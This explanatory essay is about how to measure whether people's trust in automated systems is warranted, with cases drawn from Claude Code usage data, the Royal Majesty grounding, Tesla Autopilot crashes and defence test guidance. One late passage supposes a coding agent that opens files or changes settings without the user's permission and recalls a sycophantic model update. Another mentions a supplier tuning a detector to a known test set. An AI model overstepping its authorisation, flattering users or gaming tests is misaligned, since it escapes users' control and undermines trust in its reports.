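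Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how users supervise the agent Claude Code as they gain experience. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

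Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each step in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be sensible, like the mechanic rechecking only a sample of blades.

Other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing an inconvenient default setting. The experienced group may also consist largely of people who trusted the agent from the start, since someone who found it unreliable and gave it up after 20 sessions would not be among the users with 750.

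Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Anthropic classified using its own model, Claude, users were supplying missing context or correcting the agent in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had already received enough help to carry on alone.

These logs cannot show whether trust is warranted, because two programmers with the same interruption rate can differ in how well they catch mistakes. Two programmers could each interrupt nine turns out of 100, with each agent going wrong in ten. If the first interrupts eight of the ten wrong turns, while the second interrupts at random and catches about one, only the first can tell when the agent needs watching. To show this difference, the logs would have to record which turns were wrong, but most mistakes are not recorded until someone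 finds a bug.

How users respond to new models is a better test of whether their trust is warranted. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users were building up trust, trying more ambitious tasks and benefiting from improvements to the product. The smooth rise does not show whether the models' quality drove users' trust, since users may need weeks to notice an improvement.

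The closest thing to such evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People intervened less as the agent got better, as we would expect if their trust was warranted. But Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, and the users worked for the company that made it. They might also have intervened less simply because they were used to the tool.

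Researchers face a similar difficulty when they use logs to measure how much an agent helps. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examines 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. One likely reason is that people give agents small jobs they would otherwise never have done, so the estimates count time as saved that nobody would have spent.

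Anthropic also warns against applying its findings beyond software, where users can run code to see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking an answer may require as much expertise as producing it. Light supervision that works for a programmer could therefore leave a lawyer with errors she can't quickly find.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Accident investigators can reconstruct what a crew saw and did almost minute by minute, which is not possible from approval logs. On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger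 Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The ship used GPS to find its position. About 52 minutes after it left port, the cable to the GPS antenna separated, according to an NTSB letter about the accident. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it kept steering by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites. For more than 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship about half a mile further off course each hour.

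The receiver did signal the change, with a one-second series of chirps like those of a wristwatch, and from then on it displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about the size of a playing card. It could also have set off an external alarm, but no one had connected one. The officers knew what the letters meant and had seen them before, but all testified that they had not noticed them on this voyage.

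Soon after leaving port, the navigator had compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate system based on radio signals from land, and found that the two agreed to within about a mile. The test was sound, but it showed only that the receiver was working properly before the cable failed some 20 minutes later. The later hourly positions on the chart all came from the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice on the second afternoon and again found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the master discovered that night.

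Several signs of trouble followed in the last hours.

| Time | What the crew could have noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | An object appeared on the radar where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the shipping lane. Glare from the sun kept him from seeing it. | He took it for the buoy and told the master that the ship had passed it. |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. | The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. |
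| About 21:45 | The second officer had not seen the next buoy. | He told the master that he had. |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. | The second officer acknowledged it but took no action. |
| 22:25 | The ship had already swerved unexpectedly, and the master had seen on the radar how close Nantucket was. | The ship ran aground before the helmsman could turn it. |

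The second officer said he reported the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master repeatedly visited the bridge and looked at the chart and the radar's map, which both showed the ship close to its planned course. But the chart and the map relied on the same faulty positions as the autopilot, so their agreement gave him no new evidence. Treating that agreement as additional evidence is the double-counting that Kong and colleagues modelled.

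The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the design of the bridge system, the procedures for using it, the company for inadequate training, and the second officer for ignoring the signs. The company had told officers to check the ship's position at least every half hour, but had not told them how or required them to compare the GPS with Loran-C.

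The officers may have had good reason to trust the GPS on earlier voyages. But after the cable separated, the receiver's positions steadily got worse and the officers' trust did not change. Their trust on that voyage was therefore unwarranted and, in Lee and See's terms, lacked temporal specificity.

Telling the officers to trust automation less would have helped only if it had led them to check their position against an independent source. An officer who doubted the GPS but checked it against the radar map would have got the same wrong position. The Loran-C receiver showed the correct position when the master finally had it checked. A loud alarm, or an autopilot that stopped accepting positions marked as invalid, would have worked even if the officers trusted the system completely.

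### Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

The GPS on the Royal Majesty broke down, but people can also rely too much on a system that is working as designed. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed a long investigation into Autopilot in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do.

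The agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. At least 13 of the crashes, which killed 14 people in total, involved foreseeable driver misuse.

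NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in the 109 frontal crashes for which the agency could work this out. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers more than 150 metres in five seconds. Among 135 cases with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

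These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged. In an earlier investigation, which closed without identifying a defect trend, NHTSA had noted that Tesla monitored whether drivers' hands were on the wheel and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the journey if they ignored its alerts. But a system can fulfill the contract "keeps the driver's hands on the wheel" without ensuring that the driver watches the road, which is what mattered.

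NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot responds to manual steering, as well as its name. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from taking part. Competing systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Other companies used words such as "assist" or "team" in their names, but "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and, in NHTSA's view, may lead people to trust the system too much. In Liao and Sundar's terms, such a name is an untruthful cue.

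The investigation shows that drivers failed to respond, but it shows less clearly why. NHTSA did not measure how much they trusted Autopilot. Some may have believed that it would stop for any obstacle. Others may have known its limits but let their attention wander because watching a machine that rarely needs help is dull. A more modest name would help the first group much more than the second, who need a system that detects when they stop looking at the road.

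In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its vehicles with Autopilot, about two million in the US, and promised better warnings and controls. NHTSA then opened a further query into whether the remedy worked. California's regulators separately accused Tesla of false advertising over the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* reports Tesla's reply that the state had implicitly approved the branding by failing to object for years. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name Autopilot had misled consumers. The ruling did not decide how many crashes the name had caused.

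### What accident reports leave out

Neither investigation can show how often trust in these systems was well placed. NHTSA could not calculate how often cars crash with Autopilot on, because Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. The agency instead based its finding on the pattern of what drivers did and how long they had to react.

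Accident reports that describe high trust are also weak evidence that trust caused the accidents. If officers trusted their GPS completely on nine voyages in ten, and this made no difference to their chance of running aground, nine in ten grounding reports would still describe complete trust. To learn whether trust matters, investigators would have to compare voyages that ended in groundings with similar ones that ended safely. The evidence from the Royal Majesty is stronger because the NTSB could trace how each of the officers' decisions depended on the false positions.

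Knowing that the ship ran aground also makes the yellow light and the discoloured water look like obvious signs of danger. But lookouts report lights on most nights, and nearly all of them are harmless. The reports do not record how often an officer on another voyage ignored a strange light, trusted the GPS and was right.

Accident reports also don't show how much work it would take to avoid every such accident. If mechanics accept the crack detector's all-clear on 100,000 blades and ten of those blades are cracked, investigators may eventually write ten reports about overreliance. Rechecking all the blades by hand, at three minutes each, would have taken 5,000 hours. That work might be well worth doing for a part that can bring down an aircraft and a waste for one that cannot, but the airline could not judge whether it was worthwhile from the ten reports alone.

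The Air Force's list of confirmed saves fills part of this gap for the F-16, because it records occasions when leaving the system on was the right decision. There is no similar record for drivers, because nobody files a report when someone using Autopilot looks up in time and brakes for a stopped lorry.

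## How to evaluate a system for warranted trust in its context of use

Before the airline lets mechanics rely on the crack detector for long-haul engines, it needs to know whether their trust in it would be warranted for that use. It has to measure the detector's ability and the mechanics' trust, and test whether the trust depends on the ability. Official guidance covers the two measurements in much more detail than the test.

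### What official bodies ask for

In 2023, the Pentagon's research office and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust, the match between people's trust in a system and its ability. No established standards existed, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. CaTE started as a pilot with about $20 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*.

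CaTE published a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. A third-party research note, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), describes its emphasis as "system trustworthiness and operator trust". Testers need to measure both to judge whether an operator's trust matches the system's trustworthiness, but they could find that a weapon is capable and its operator is confident without learning whether the capability caused the confidence.

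Other work from the centre concentrates on either the system or the user. In *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*, Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues (2025) give developers steps for preparing data. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues measured trust among more than 80 soldiers, partly with a survey written for AI weapons. They also rebuilt a live exercise as a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. Researchers could use a virtual copy to study the system and the user together, because they could make the weapon less accurate without changing how it looks to the soldiers.

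The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats trust as a feature of people and trustworthiness as a feature of systems that testers can measure more objectively than trust. It asks testers to find out when a system works, when it fails, where its performance is uncertain, and whether the interface gives each person enough information to do their job. These mainly measure the system, and the department concedes that its models and measures for human-AI teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook covers military systems that act physically and leaves out decision aids, so it would not apply even to a military version of the crack detector.

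*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a US defence testing briefing from the same month, proposes a different trustworthiness metric: a set of checklists about how a team built its system. One covers whether end users helped to write the requirements and whether the team defined the limits of the hardware. Each answer leads to advice for testers. If the team defined those limits, testers should test up to them, and if it did not, they should test until the hardware fails. The checklists are useful for planning, but a team could satisfy every item and still build a detector that misses cracks.

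The briefing takes its definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. One defines trustworthiness as the degree to which an information system can be expected to keep information confidential, intact and available. By that definition, a detector that stored every photograph securely would be trustworthy even if it missed every crack. NIST's framework for managing AI risk also describes the system, but it suits the hangar better because its broader list of qualities includes validity and reliability.

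The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness as the ability to verifiably meet stakeholders' expectations. This definition is closer to a contract because it compares the system with what someone expects of it and requires evidence. However, it still measures the system, and the result depends on whether the expectations are sensible. A poor detector could satisfy mechanics who expected little, while an excellent one could disappoint mechanics who thought it also found corrosion.

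Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can, among other things, remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Awareness is easier to achieve than appropriate reliance. A mechanic could explain automation bias in a training course and still accept every all-clear on a busy evening, so an airline would have to measure what she does to know whether the design worked.

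Providers have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The European Commission proposed moving the dates for duties that included human oversight, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The final amendment postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by sector-specific laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

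### When a test deserves trust

Trust based on test results is trust in the test, so Jacovi and colleagues require the evaluation to be trustworthy as well as the system. An evaluation is trustworthy if only a system that can keep the contract could pass it. They name three conditions for such an evaluation.

The data must represent the cases that users will meet, and the recorded answers must be correct. Suppose an airline opens only the engines where the detector flagged a blade. If 100 blades are cracked and the detector flags 90 of them, the other 10 never enter the records, and the detector appears to have found every crack. To find the misses, the airline would have to open some engines that the detector had cleared.

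Conditions must also stay similar between the test and later use. A new camera, a different cleaning fluid or several more years of wear could change the photographs enough to make the old test result irrelevant, even if the contract and the engine type are the same.

The third condition is that the metric must measure whether the system can keep the contract. Overall accuracy fails this condition when cracks are rare. If one blade in 1,000 is cracked, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. The airline needs to know what share of cracked blades the detector flags and what share of sound blades it flags by mistake.

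No single source of evidence easily meets all three conditions. Records from service are realistic, but the airline can't choose which cases they contain and often doesn't know the right answers. A prepared test set has known answers and can focus on a particular contract, such as finding hairline cracks, but its mix of cases may differ from that of everyday work. Jacovi and colleagues also accept an expert's opinion as evidence, though users then have to judge the expert.

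A system's good record at one task may not warrant trusting it with another. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that earlier tests had included a few interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features that the tests had not included.

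The system's record against missiles was good evidence for the contract "hits incoming missiles" but poor evidence for "leaves friendly aircraft alone". Operators had the time and the means to check the tracks and stop both attacks, but the Army had trained them to trust the system. Razin and Alexander write that many factors contributed to the deaths, and that the absence of any one would have prevented them. They conclude that test teams should assess both trust and trustworthiness, and warn against designing systems to maximise trust, although vendors have an interest in doing so.

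### A test plan for the crack detector

The airline could evaluate the detector for long-haul engines in seven steps. It should set the pass marks before it sees any results, since a manager who has already paid for the detector may be tempted to lower them.

| Step | Result that blocks release | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the contract and the context | Mechanics expect the detector to do something that the contract leaves out | Correct their beliefs, or extend the contract and the detector |
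| 2. Test the detector on each type of blade | It falls below the pass mark on any type | Retrain it, or limit it to the types it passed |
| 3. Record trust and the reasons for it | Mechanics trust it where it is weak, or for reasons unrelated to its ability | Correct their beliefs with the new results |
| 4. Change the detector's real quality | Mechanics let too many extra misses through | Give them feedback, and add an alarm that does not depend on their noticing |
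| 5. Score reliance blade by blade | Mechanics accept wrong verdicts about as readily as right ones | Change the display or procedure, or narrow the detector's use |
| 6. Compare the team with each party alone | The team finds fewer cracks than mechanics do without the detector | Keep the detector out of service, or divide the work differently |
| 7. Repeat after any change | An earlier result no longer holds | Go back to the tested version or the tested use |

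The contract might be "flags at least 95% of cracked blades in long-haul engines, photographed with this hangar's cameras, and wrongly flags at most 5% of sound ones". The airline should then ask the mechanics what they think the detector does. Razin and Alexander point out that a system can be 93% accurate at one task and still be unsuitable if the operator needs it for another.

The airline also has to decide whose trust each piece of evidence should support. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) recommends replacing general talk of trust with assurance cases, which set out the claim, the argument and the evidence that a particular person needs. A single "trustworthiness" score would help neither the mechanic, who needs to know which blades to recheck, nor the aviation regulator, who needs to know how many cracked blades will return to service.

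For the second step, the airline needs enough cracked blades of each type. If the detector flags all of 59 randomly chosen cracked blades, the airline can be 95% confident that it flags more than 95% of such blades. If it misses one, the airline needs 93 blades for the same confidence. The airline can't save money by pooling the types. Suppose it tests 360 cracked compressor blades and 40 cracked turbine blades, and the detector flags 356 and 28. The overall detection rate is 96%, which looks like a pass, but the rate for turbine blades is only 70%.

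Retraining would be the best remedy if the supplier has enough photographs of cracked turbine blades. Otherwise the airline could use the detector on compressor blades only and inspect turbine blades by hand. Disabling the software for turbine blades would be safer than asking mechanics to ignore some of its results.

For the third step, the airline can use one of the trust questionnaires but should ask about each type of blade separately. Razin and Alexander recommend short surveys during a task and longer ones before and after. They also distinguish scales that measure only whether someone trusts a system from those that also show why. The airline can check the stated reasons by showing mechanics photographs and asking them to predict the detector's verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues call this ability to predict simulatability. Mechanics who cannot predict where the detector fails are unlikely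 to overrule it when they should, although their predictions do not measure trust itself.

A high trust score should not count in the detector's favour. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which even data scientists came to trust their models without warrant, although they partly understood the mathematics. A low score does not block release by itself, but it is a sign to the airline that mechanics may ignore a good system.

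The fourth step is the manipulation test, in which the crew works with a degraded detector that looks the same as the normal one. The pass mark should be the maximum number of cracks the crew may let through. Suppose mechanics working alone miss 10 of 200 cracked blades, and the degraded detector misses 60. If the airline wants the crew to miss no more cracked blades with the degraded detector than with no detector, the crew can let through at most 10 of those 60, assuming it never dismisses a correct flag.

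Many crews would probably fail. Participants in the chatbot experiment by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang accepted about half of the wrong answers. Razin and Alexander describe simulated emergencies in which people followed robots they had already seen make serious mistakes. If the crew fails, the airline can test the detector every morning on blades of known condition and switch it off when its score falls. The mechanics' trust would then depend partly on the detector's ability, because the shutdown would alert them to a decline even if they could not see it themselves.

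For the fifth step, the airline can record the mechanics' verdicts before and after they see the detector's verdict, as the controlled experiments did, and score each type of blade separately. A crew that overrules the detector sensibly on compressor blades could have a respectable average score even if it accepts all the detector's verdicts on turbine blades.

For the sixth step, each mechanic can examine half the blades with the detector and half without it, while her colleagues do the reverse, so that neither condition gets the easier blades. If mechanics using the detector find more cracks than mechanics alone but fewer than the detector alone, the airline can still approve release, because passengers are safer than before. But it has reason to ask what the mechanics' review contributes. They might help more by checking only the blades on which the detector performs poorly.

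The airline has to repeat these tests because trust, trustworthiness and the match between them all change over time, as *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) points out. An update can upset the match without changing the detector's overall score. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 200 cracks, eight of them in turbine blades, and mechanics recheck every turbine blade by hand without error. Two cracks get through. After an update, the detector still misses 10, but now eight are in compressor blades and two are in turbine blades. If the mechanics still recheck only the turbine blades, eight cracks get through.

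Newly hired mechanics need the steps that involve people, while a new engine type sends the airline back to the first step.

### Why a release should depend on conduct

The same test plan would suit other kinds of AI. Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent, and internal tests show that it sometimes opens files or changes settings without the user's permission. The agent has failed the second step because it breaks a contract such as "does only what the user has authorised", and the developer should hold it back even if early users love it.

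Approval ratings would be a poor way to find this fault. A user who asks an agent to fix a program may be delighted with the result and never learn that the agent opened files without her permission. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 had shown that user approval can badly mislead a developer. The later decision was based on the model's behaviour rather than users' opinions of it. But the tests were OpenAI's own, so outsiders who take the decision as evidence of good judgement are trusting the company and its tests.

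### What the tests cost and what they miss

Rare failures take the longest to test for. If one blade in 1,000 is cracked, the airline would need about 59,000 ordinary photographs to get 59 of cracked blades. At 200 blades a day, that would take most of a year for a single type. The airline could use scrapped blades instead, but those may have larger cracks that are easier to find. Mechanics who see dozens of cracked blades in a test may also look more carefully than they would in a normal week, when they expect to see one.

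Mechanics would notice a decline in the detector even more slowly through everyday use. At 200 blades a day, a cracked blade arrives about once every five days. If the detector's miss rate rose from 5% to 50%, it would go from missing a crack every 100 days to missing one every ten, and the crew would learn of a miss only if someone later found the crack. If the airline mixed photographs of 20 known cracked blades into each day's work, the same decline would cause about ten misses on the first day. The software would have to keep these photographs out of the real aircraft records, and the mechanics would have 20 more blades to review each day.

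Sometimes evaluators cannot check every answer. The airline can take an engine apart to find out whether a blade is cracked, but it cannot afford to do this for every engine. Taking apart a random sample of the engines that the detector has cleared would give an unbiased estimate of its misses, though an imprecise one if the sample is small. Having a panel of experienced mechanics judge the blades would cost less, but they may miss the same hairline cracks as the detector, and the test would then count those misses as right answers.

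The manipulation test usually requires some deception, because mechanics who know the detector has become worse will trust it less for that reason alone. The airline could get the mechanics' consent to sessions in which the detector's quality may vary, use only blades that will never fly again, and explain afterwards what it changed. However, the advance notice may make them more careful than usual, so the test would underestimate their over-reliance. The explanation may also leave them suspicious of the real detector, so the airline should measure their trust again before they return to work.

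Frequent updates multiply all this work. If the steps that involve people occupy 20 mechanics for two days, one full test takes 40 working days of their time. Repeating it for monthly updates would take 480 working days a year, more than two full-time jobs. The airline could instead run each update on a fixed set of known blades and call in mechanics only if the pattern of errors changes. It could also refuse to install any update it hasn't tested.

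A fixed set becomes less useful if the supplier learns which blades it contains, because the supplier could tune the detector to those blades without improving it on others. The Department of Defense's guidebook cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The airline should therefore keep the contents of the set secret and replace some of the blades regularly.

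### Checking the match while people work

Researchers have begun to build systems that continuously compare users' trust in an AI with its trustworthiness. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tested one with 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. During the sessions, researchers secretly altered some prompts to add flaws, corrections or explanations. The system estimated the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracted trustworthiness from trust, and displayed a warning if the gap was too large in either direction.

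The system's estimated trustworthiness is the share of evidence in its favour plus half the undecided share. At the start, 0.85 of the evidence was in favour, none was against and 0.15 was undecided, which gives an estimate of 0.925. The user's trust was estimated mostly from whether she accepted the chatbot's responses, and partly from her ratings.

The starting value of 0.925 came from the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. Users' initial trust, estimated from a questionnaire, ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so the software classified all 15 people as trusting the chatbot too little before they had sent it a message. Using the benchmark score breaks Jacovi and colleagues' condition that test data should represent the task, since a good score on general knowledge is weak evidence of skill at legal analysis. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from evidence about the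 task, or leaving the comparison blank until there is enough evidence.

When the researchers made the chatbot worse, users' estimated trust did not change in 16 of 25 cases. The standard warning also had little effect. When it appeared alone to users who seemed to trust the chatbot too much, their trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. Both results suggest that people may miss a decline even when software is tracking it. But the researchers chose the flaws and judged their severity themselves, so some flaws may have been too small to deserve a reaction.

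Correcting the chatbot's response narrowed the gap in all six cases of apparent over-trust by raising the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. The software counts this as a better match. In the terms of the airline's plan, this remedy fixes the system and does not try to change the user's beliefs. That is reasonable if the correction lasts, but correcting one response does not improve the next.

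The size of the gap was also hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues set the strictest limit for legal tasks because they considered these the riskiest, but the gap exceeded its limit least often there, in 64% of steps compared with 82% for financial tasks. The two estimates come from different kinds of evidence, and nobody has shown that 0.7 on one is equivalent to 0.7 on the other. Even a gap of zero would not show that trust is warranted, because the two estimates could match by chance.

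Ding and colleagues conclude that such software should keep the evidence behind each estimate and not act on the difference alone. In the hangar, the difference could grow because the detector had started to miss cracks or because mechanics had started to accept its results without looking. The airline should take the detector out of service in the first case and talk to the mechanics in the second. To tell which has happened, it could track the detector's daily score on blades whose condition is known and, separately, the share of wrong all-clears on those blades that the mechanics accept.
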